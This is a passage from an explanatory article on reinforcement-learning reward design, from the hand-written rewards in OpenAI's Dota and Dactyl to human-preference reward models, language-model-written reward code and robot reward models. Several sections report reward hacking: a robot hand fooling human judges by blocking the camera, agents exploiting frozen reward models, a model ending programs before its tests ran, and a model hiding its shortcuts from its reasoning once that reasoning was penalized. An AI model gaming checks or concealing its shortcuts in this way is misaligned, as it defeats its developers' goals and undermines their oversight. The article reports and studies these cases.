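OpenAI came closest to linking these projects explicitly to human feedback when it gave up robotics. A spokesperson, quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team*, mentioned the Rubik's cube project and then said that approaches such as reinforcement learning with human feedback led to faster progress. The statement does not mention the work of writing rewards. Wojciech Zaremba, who had led the robotics team, gave a different reason in *What could make AI conscious?*, an episode of the podcast Gradient Dissent. He said robotics lacked the large amounts of data available in other fields.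 He also said that the big surprise of the Dota project was how well existing methods worked at a large enough scale, and that OpenAI's research on human feedback began out of concern for safety.

On the podcast TalkRL, John Schulman, the first author of the PPO paper, explained why he had moved to human feedback. He said that a learning algorithm needs a reward function and asked where it comes from. In benchmarks, he said, researchers write one in code, but this doesn't work outside a simulator. He was talking about benchmarks in general. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have argued in print that the effort of writing the Dota or Dactyl reward was a reason to learn rewards from people, so the link is an inference.

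### Dota and Dactyl with human judges

The inference is weaker than it looks because both projects had a goal that a program could compute. In Dota, for example, a program can read the winner from the game. Human comparisons could have replaced only the shaped reward terms, and they would probably not have been a good replacement.

A 1.7-second clip is about 1/1,600 of a 45-minute game. Someone comparing two such clips would have to judge by health, gold and nearby enemies, which are roughly what OpenAI's table already contains. Comparing two whole games would take 90 minutes and produce one answer, which the game's result often already gives. Experienced players could perhaps have compared clips of a minute or two and helped set the weights, for example by showing how much gold a tower is worth. But they would also have passed on their own habits. Labelers might well have mistaken the one-against-one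 bot's baiting for bad play, as OpenAI's engineers did at first, and trained the bot to stop.

Dactyl's simulator provided the exact angle to the target. A person watching a video could hardly tell whether the block had turned three degrees closer, so comparisons would have given a noisier version of a formula that already worked. They also would not have saved the months of work on the simulator or fixed the wrist problem, which appeared only on the real robot.

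So the two projects provide little direct support for learned rewards, but they do show how useful it is to measure success separately from the reward, for example by Dota's win rate.

### Text, where no formula exists

A good summary has no such measure. The ROUGE score counts how many words a summary shares with one that a person wrote, but a summary can share many words and still be wrong. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI studied tasks of this kind in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They trained a 774-million-parameter version of the language model GPT-2 with PPO, the algorithm behind OpenAI Five and Dactyl. Labelers picked the best of four texts, and a reward model learned to predict their choices using the Bradley–Terry formula extended to four options.

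The agent did not train on the reward model's score alone. For a text y written in response to x, the reward was

R = r(x, y) − β ln(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)),

where r is the score, π(y|x) is the probability of the text under the model in training and ρ(y|x) its probability under the original model. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from ordinary language. With β = 0.1, a text that has become ten times as likely as before costs 0.23 points, on a scale where the scores of the original model's texts have a standard deviation of 1. Without the penalty, training produced strings of repeated words that the reward model happened to score highly.

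In one task, the model had to continue a passage from a book in a positive and happy tone. After it was trained on 5,000 human comparisons, labelers preferred its continuations to the original model's 88 percent of the time. They also preferred it 77 percent of the time to a model trained on an automatic measure of sentiment, a classifier built from product reviews. This is much better evidence for learned rewards than anything in Dota or Dactyl, because it compares human feedback directly with a ready-made measure on a task that has no correct formula for the reward.

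Summarization went less well, even with 60,000 comparisons. The trained models mostly copied whole sentences from the source, which made up 98 percent of the sentences in their summaries of news articles and 71 percent in their summaries of Reddit posts. Copying kept the summaries accurate. By the researchers' own count, 29 of 30 news summaries made only claims that the article supported, compared with 19 of 30 from a model trained on human-written examples. Labelers preferred the trained models' summaries to human-written ones 84 percent of the time for news and 96 percent for Reddit, but they slightly preferred summaries that just copied the first three sentences of the source.

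Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labelers checked mainly for copying, since this is a quick way to confirm that a summary is accurate. If so, the reward model learned the labelers' shortcut and the agent learned to satisfy it. The researchers noticed because they read the summaries themselves. They warn that if the same labelers provide both the training data and the evaluation, good results show only that the model has learned to please them. Tasks that most need a learned reward often lack an independent check like the win rate.

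### The labor of labeling

Comparing clips also takes work, though less expertise than writing a reward. For an Atari game, Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours and cost $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing cost about $25. Ibarz and colleagues used up to 6,800 comparisons per game and complained that a person provides only a few hundred bits of information per hour. Adding an expert's recorded games typically halved the human time needed to reach the same performance. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) criticized the 2017 method for requiring thousands of labels and constant human supervision while the agent trains.

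People have to keep supplying comparisons because the agent's behavior changes. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the beginning, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and it repeated the same rally endlessly. A reward model for OpenAI Five might have needed new comparisons throughout the ten-month run, whereas the hand-written table needed only minor changes.

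Ziegler and colleagues found that, for the happy continuations, labels collected before training worked just as well as labels collected during it. For summaries, labelers preferred the model trained with continuing feedback about two-thirds of the time. Continuing feedback was hard to manage because a fault in labeling, reward modeling or training could break the whole run, and the team often discovered poor labels only after a run had ended. They planned to collect labels in large batches instead, with training in between.

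Human labelers also often disagree with each other. When choosing one of four texts, two labelers made the same choice 38 percent of the time for sentiment and 46 percent for Reddit summaries, compared with 25 percent by chance. Even the researchers agreed with each other only about 60 percent of the time.

Schulman worries less about such noise than about consistent biases, and the Bradley–Terry formula shows why. If people answer at random one time in ten, a clip they would otherwise prefer 90 percent of the time still wins 86 percent of the time, so the order of good and bad stays the same. But if people choose the longer of two equally good answers 60 percent of the time, the reward model will learn to score it ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 points higher, and the agent can earn those points by padding its answers. Schulman mentions this preference for long answers and says that clear instructions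 to raters can counteract it.

### Exploiting a learned reward

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way that defeats its purpose, as the boat did. It also happens with learned rewards. OpenAI's 2017 post shows a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead moved its hand between the camera and the object. It only appeared to be holding the object, and the human judges approved. The team fixed this by adding thick white lines to the picture to help the judges estimate depth. The trick would not have worked with a hand-written reward based on the object's position in the simulator.

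Ibarz and colleagues deliberately induced reward hacking. They took reward models from successful training runs, stopped updating them and used them to train new agents from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents exploited flaws in the reward models, so the predicted reward rose steeply while the actual game score collapsed. The original agents had not done this for long, because people kept comparing clips during training and could mark a new trick as bad once it became common. The researchers concluded that continuing feedback prevents reward hacking in Atari, and noted that agents also exploit hand-written rewards. Leike and colleagues cite these experiments but still say this kind of reward hacking may be the greatest weakness of their approach.

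Ordinary programming errors can also do more damage than the level-25 bug did in Dota. A change to Ziegler and colleagues' code reversed the sign of the reward. This would normally have produced gibberish, but the same change reversed the sign of the penalty for drifting, so the model kept writing fluent text. Because labelers were instructed to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, the model soon wrote nothing else. The team was asleep during training and found out only when it had finished.

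### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Later research has measured how far a reward and real quality diverge during training. The best-known experiments, which Gao and colleagues first reported in 2022, trained against one reward model and measured quality with a second. The first model's score kept rising, while the second's rose and then fell. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that the second model was a synthetic stand-in for human judgment, so these curves do not directly show how people would have judged the answers.

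*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, finds that the problem persists in reinforcement learning from human feedback and in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. It also occurs when a program picks the highest-scoring of several answers. Retraining the reward model on new feedback slows the drift, which fits the Atari results, but each round helps less than the last.

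*Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal reasoning model on a proxy reward, an imperfect substitute for the accuracy the researchers wanted. The proxy hardly helped at any stage of training. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50 to 33 percent. By the end of training, the model had lost 43 percentage points of accuracy on a larger set of 320 questions. It got 141 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and only 4 right that it had previously missed. Its answers had also grown by 86 words on average and contained more citations and legal jargon.

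Such a decline is not inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Khalaf and colleagues of what happens when a program selects answers by an imperfect score. Depending on the conditions, quality can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. A reward that is too high by the same amount for every answer does no harm, because it still ranks the answers correctly. Errors matter when they favor something the agent can produce more of, such as length or legal jargon.

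*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends checking during training whether the reward still agrees with an independent measure of quality, since a rising reward is little evidence of improvement once the two diverge. Checking a summary or a legal answer this way requires someone to read the text.

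## Reward code written by language models and other ways to save the labor

Human comparisons save designers from writing a reward but create work for labelers. Since 2023, researchers have increasingly used other machine-learning models to do this work. Some have a language model write the reward as code, and others train one model to judge videos of many robot tasks.

Designing a reward takes three kinds of work, and these methods save different amounts of each. The designer has to write the terms, which in Dota included rewards for gold, towers and health, and tune the weights, which set how much each term counts. The designer also has to decide what the agent should achieve. This was easy in Dota because the rules define winning, but it can be the hardest part for a household robot.

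### How Eureka works

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, had the language model GPT-4 write rewards for simulated robots. Their program works in rounds:

1. GPT-4 receives a short description of the task and the parts of the simulator's code that define its variables, such as the position of each fingertip. The researchers leave out any existing reward code.
2. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions independently of each other. Some contain errors and do not run, but in every environment at least one of the first 16 did.
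3. A separate policy trains on each working reward with PPO. The program then scores every policy with a fixed measure of success.
4. The program picks the reward whose policy scored highest and summarizes its training in text, listing how the value of each reward term and the success score changed over time.
5. GPT-4 receives this reward and the summary, and writes 16 revised versions.

GPT-4 wrote 400 reward functions for each task, over five searches of five rounds each. The summary in step 4 helps because it shows which terms the policy is learning from. When GPT-4 received only the success score, average performance on one group of tasks fell by 28.6 percent.

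The paper illustrates the revisions with a reward for turning an object in a robot hand. The first version added the distance between the object and the nearest fingertip to the reward, so the hand would have earned more by keeping its fingers away. The revision replaced this with a term that is highest when a finger touches the object. It also added a penalty for spinning the object too fast. If ω is the speed of rotation, the penalty above a speed of 0.5 is

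0.2 × e^(−5(ω − 0.5)).

This lowers the reward by 0.12 points at a speed of 0.6 but by only about 0.001 at 1.5, so the penalty almost disappears when the object spins fast. Eureka keeps a reward if the resulting policy scores well, whether or not each term does what its name suggests. But because the reward is ordinary code, a person can find such a fault by reading it, which isn't possible with a neural reward model.

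### Comparison with expert rewards

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 tasks with ten kinds of robot. Twenty of the tasks required two Shadow hands working together. Eureka's rewards matched or beat the benchmark designers' own on 24 of the 29 tasks, with an average improvement of 52 percent.

The efforts being compared were unequal. Eureka chose among hundreds of rewards using the same success score that decided the comparison, while each human-written reward was a single finished design. But PPO's settings had been tuned for the human rewards, which put Eureka at a disadvantage. When GPT-4 started from the human reward on selected tasks, the result was better than both the human reward and Eureka's own. The researchers suggest that designers usually know which variables matter but are less good at combining them.

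Eureka also produced the first fast pen spinning by a simulated Shadow hand, the same model of hand that Dactyl used. The policy first learned to turn the pen to random orientations, using a reward that Eureka had written, and then trained with the same reward on the sequence of orientations that makes up a spin. A policy that trained on the spin from the beginning never completed a single turn, so the order of the tasks mattered as well as the reward. The result was impressive in 2023, five years after every training setup in Plappert and colleagues' tests had failed with a pen. Ma and colleagues did not try it on a real hand.

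Eureka depends on a success score that people supply. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) points out that Eureka can refine a reward but can't define good performance. OpenAI's two projects had such scores, so Eureka could in principle have written both rewards. For Dota, the obstacle would have been the amount of computing required. A small training run took a week on 128 GPUs, so testing 16 rewards side by side would have occupied 2,048 GPUs for a week. Five rounds would have taken more than a month.

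### Better searches

Eureka bases each round only on the best reward from the round before, so one bad round can lose a good reward. Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *R²E*, keep the five best rewards found so far. They also give the language model three different jobs: inventing new terms, making small changes that steady the training, and combining two good rewards. They compared R²E with Eureka and two other successors, REvolve and RF-Agent, using the language model Qwen3-Max for all four. These are the scores on two tasks with robot hands:

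| Reward | Shadow hand | Allegro hand |
|---|---|---|
| Success only | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Written by the benchmark's designers | 6.9 | 11.4 |
| Eureka | 4.9 | 19.2 |
| RF-Agent | 8.0 | 20.4 |
| REvolve | 8.2 | 22.0 |
| R²E | 9.0 | 23.4 |

On the Shadow hand, Eureka did worse than the human-written reward, although it had matched or beaten that benchmark's rewards in 2023 with GPT-4. The outcome evidently depends on the language model and on luck in the search. R²E's lead over REvolve on this hand is smaller than the variation between runs. As the first row shows, these simulated hands learned almost nothing from a reward for success alone. This is some evidence that Dactyl needed its progress term, although the simulator and training settings were different.

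Searching still takes a lot of compute because every candidate requires its own training run. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of candidates per round on two tasks. The success rate was 20 percent with one candidate, 51 percent with two and 100 percent with eight. A strong language model may need fewer attempts, but comparisons often limit the search to save compute. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) used GPT-6 Astra in a Eureka-style baseline with only two rounds of two candidates, which may have weakened the baseline.

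### Judging behavior instead of a score

A success score can hide bad behavior. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a simulated humanoid was supposed to walk to a package, stand behind it and push it gently to a target. The robot trained with Eureka's reward threw the package instead, which counted as success because the package reached the target.

Their system, the Reward Design Agent, divides the instruction into steps and uses a model that can interpret video to judge each one. In one round, the robot pushed the box by leaning its chest against it. The video model gave half marks for the step of placing both hands on the box and described the problem. The system then rewrote the reward so that forward movement earned points only while both hands touched the box. For this task, agreement with the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the success rate had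 already reached 100 percent early on.

Over four humanoid tasks, the agent scored 0.70 for agreement, Eureka 0.47, and the human-written rewards from the benchmark, HumanoidBench, 0.25. The agent's success rate was 42 percent, slightly below Eureka's, and the rate for the benchmark's rewards was 8 percent. Two things weaken these results. Another language model, GPT-4.1, rated the agreement, so it may miss the same errors as the system. Also, simple scripts could exploit HumanoidBench's walking rewards, so the benchmark's rewards are not a demanding standard.

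In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) went further and used no success score. In this car-racing game, GT Sophy, an agent with a reward that experts had refined over time, already drove better than the best human players. The new system received only a request to win races while obeying the rules and showing good sportsmanship. In each of four rounds, a language model wrote ten rewards and the system trained agents on five of them. A second model compared the agents in pairs, using video and driving data, and a Bradley–Terry formula turned its choices into a ranking. One of the researchers then watched the best agent and wrote down what should change.

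| | With a person's comments | With a language model's comments |
|---|---|---|
| Searches whose final agent drove cleanly enough | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Searches whose final agent beat GT Sophy | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The model's choices agreed with those of people who knew the game 74 percent of the time, and those people agreed with each other 79 percent of the time. A person was therefore not needed mainly to compare agents. Without a person's comments, the agents tended to spend too long touching other cars or driving off the track. A few written comments replaced thousands of clip comparisons, though the experiment covered one car on one track and the person commenting was an author of the paper.

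The system did not solve the problem of how to weight the terms of a reward. Its rewards differed considerably as written, but the differences almost vanished when the researchers adjusted the weights to match the best reward. Apparently the language model had written much the same terms every time, and much of the difference between a good reward and a mediocre one came from the weights. Ma and colleagues call better weight tuning an open problem. Trial and error is also slow here, because a full training run takes about ten days on one GPU and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles.

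### Rewards for real robot hands

*Text2Touch* (Field, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested language-model rewards on a real four-fingered Allegro hand with touch sensors in its fingertips. The hand had to keep turning an object about a given axis without resting it on the palm, sometimes with the palm facing down. The researchers adapted Eureka's method to five language models and compared the results with a carefully tuned human-written reward.

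At first, all five language models failed, and their best policies turned the object less than a fifth of a full rotation. Eureka adds a fixed bonus for success to whatever reward the language model writes, and that bonus may be far too large or too small relative to the other terms. Dactyl's designers also had to choose how large to make their bonus and penalty. Field and colleagues let the language models scale the bonus and a penalty for ending early, and gave them a list of the more than 70 available variables. With both changes, every model produced a reward that beat the human-designed one in simulation.

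| Reward written by | Variables used | Lines of code | Rotations per trial on the robot | Seconds before failure or the 30-second limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 66 | 111 | 0.99 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 35 | 1.18 | 20.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7 | 24 | 1.28 | 23.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12 | 43 | 1.37 | 25.1 |

The best policy achieved 38 percent more rotations than the policy trained with the human-written reward. The latter had kept the object in the hand longest in simulation, but it came last on the robot. Field and colleagues suggest that the other policies moved faster and so could react quickly when the object slipped, and that real touch sensors gave smoother signals than simulated ones. The other policies' advantage on the robot would not have been visible in a simulated success score, just as the trouble with Dactyl's wrist had not been visible in its simulator.

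The method was harder than the short code may suggest. The researchers generated 2,000 rewards across all language models and types of prompt, and many failed to train a working policy. People also designed the prompts, the sequence of small rotation goals and the success count.

### What researchers still write by hand

Hand-written rewards remain in use for this kind of task. Wei, Yao and Ding (2026), in *One Hand to Rule Them All*, trained simulated hands to keep a cube spinning about a vertical axis. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DexRepNet++*, trained a simulated Shadow hand to turn objects to target orientations, as Dactyl did. Both papers appeared in February 2026, and both used sums of several terms:

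| Purpose | Dactyl | Wei and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning the object | Reduction in the angle to the target | Speed of rotation, up to a limit | 1 / (angle to the target + 0.1) |
| Reaching a target | 5 points, within 0.4 radians | None, as there is no target | 250 points, within 0.1 radians |
| Keeping the object in place | −20 for a drop | Penalty for the cube's sideways or vertical speed | −10 × distance from the target position |
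| Moving the hand gently | None | Penalties for leaving the starting pose, for torque and for mechanical work | −0.0002 × sum of squared joint commands |

Wei and colleagues also define a penalty for dropping the cube, but it does not appear in the sum they print.

Liu and colleagues' larger bonus makes sense because they reward closeness to the target. A hand that holds the object just outside the tolerance earns almost 5 points per step from the orientation term, so in about 50 steps it would collect as much as the bonus for finishing. Dactyl rewards progress toward the target, so its hand earns nothing for waiting nearby, and a bonus of 5 was enough.

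The penalties for force and movement address a problem that Dactyl's reward ignored. Tao, Zhang and Zhang (2023) report in *Stable In-hand Manipulation with Finger Specific Multi-agent Shadow Reward* that policies trained on success alone often crossed their fingers or held objects by slippery edges. They added reward terms for keeping the object near the center of the palm and touching it in many places. They also argue that dense rewards are slow to learn from and cite Dactyl's long training, but this is weak evidence because most of that training went into coping with the simulator's varied physics.

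In the 2026 papers, Wei and colleagues study how to describe different robot hands to one network, and Liu and colleagues study how to represent the contact between hand and object. Neither paper is about reward design, and Wei and colleagues built their task on earlier work. Reusing a known kind of reward for a familiar task takes little effort, so a search over hundreds of candidates may not be worth the computing.

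### One reward model for many tasks

Reward code needs variables such as the object's angle, which a simulator provides but a robot in a kitchen may not. A reward model that scores camera images avoids this problem. Christiano and colleagues had to train a new reward model for every task, whereas recent models take a written instruction and are meant to work on tasks they were not trained on. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) counts 114 methods that use large pretrained models to judge robot behavior.

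*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) introduces a model of the same name, built on a pretrained model with 4 billion parameters that accepts images and text. For each frame of a video, Robometer estimates how much of the task the robot has completed, from 0 to 1, and whether it has succeeded. Given two videos, it also predicts which one shows the task done better. Its training data contain over a million recordings of people and 21 kinds of robot, including many failures.

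The researchers wanted to avoid having people label every frame. For a successful recording, they assume that progress rises steadily with time. If the training example has eight frames, the first gets a progress of 1/8, the second 2/8, and the last 1. This rule can't be used for a failure, where the robot may nearly finish and then drop the object. Robometer learns from failures through three kinds of comparison:

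- **Different outcomes.** One video shows a success and the other a failure at the same task. The model learns to prefer the success and needs no progress labels for the failure.
- **Different tasks.** The instruction is to open a drawer, and one of the videos shows a robot picking up a cup. The model learns to prefer the drawer video and to give the other a progress of 0, however well the robot handled the cup.
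- **Rewound videos.** A program takes a successful recording and plays part of it backward, so that a cup on its way to a shelf returns toward the table. The progress labels fall again, and the model learns to prefer the original.

Robometer is trained to minimize the sum of its errors in progress, success and preference. In tests in six new settings, it ranked attempts by quality 14 percent better on average than earlier models. When it was used to train real robots, success rates were 2.4 to 4.5 times those with the best alternative. Other systems also create their own examples of failure. *Dream2Reward* (2026) notes that ReWiND rewinds recordings too, and that VLAC trains on mismatched examples.

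Labels that assume steady progress keep rising even when a robot pauses halfway through a successful recording, so a model can partly learn to reward the passage of time. In their survey, Liang, Lin and colleagues tested 27 models, including Robometer, on 1,117 videos of real robots. The best models ranked whole attempts well enough to choose between them or to filter training data, but their frame-by-frame rewards followed how far a recording had advanced more closely than what the robot had achieved. This is a serious fault in a shaped reward, which is meant to give credit for individual steps.

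None of the models flagged cases where the decisive part of the scene was hidden from the camera. In 2017, a simulated grasping robot had exploited the same weakness in human judges. The survey also cites an experiment in which training against a fixed reward model raised the success rate but made the robot handle the wrong object more often. A model good enough to sort finished recordings may therefore fail once a policy trains against it.

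Lee and colleagues point out that robot reward models also need much more computation per step than a few lines of reward code. This matters in simulators that run thousands of robots at once.

### Programmed rewards for checkable answers

Developers of language models have partly moved from learned rewards back to programmed ones. If a mathematics problem has a known answer, a short program can compare the model's answer with it. For programming tasks, a program can run tests on the model's code. DeepSeek used such rewards to train R1, one of the models that later wrote rewards for the Allegro hand, on mathematics and programming. The company avoided a neural reward model for this training because the language model might exploit it and retraining the reward model would take more computing.

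This kind of reward is sparse, like the win/loss reward in Dota. It works because a pretrained language model, unlike an untrained robot hand, can already solve some of the problems, so it gets useful feedback from the start.

The check can still have loopholes. In 2025, OpenAI reported that a model in training had learned to end a program before its tests ran, which the system counted as passing them. Such tricks are easiest to find when the model mentions them in its written reasoning. In 2026, Google accidentally penalized a model's reasoning, which made the model leave more of its shortcuts unmentioned. Programmed checks also don't work for tasks like summarization.

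### Which cost each method removes

Every method saves people from writing at least some of the reward terms. The methods differ more in how they set the weights and how people express what they want.

| Method | Writing terms | Tuning weights | Deciding what is wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reusing a hand-written reward | Saved if the task is similar | Partly saved | People choose the task and its goal |
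| Human comparisons of clips | Saved | Saved | People judge many examples |
| Eureka and R²E | Saved | Replaced by many training runs | People supply a success score |
| Reward Design Agent | Saved | Replaced by many training runs | People write an instruction, and a video model interprets it |
| Gran Turismo system | Saved | Only partly solved | People write an instruction and comment on the results |
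| Robometer | Saved for each new task | Saved for each new task | People write an instruction, and the model interprets it from its training data |
| Checking answers by program | Replaced by writing a check | Mostly unnecessary | People supply correct answers or tests |
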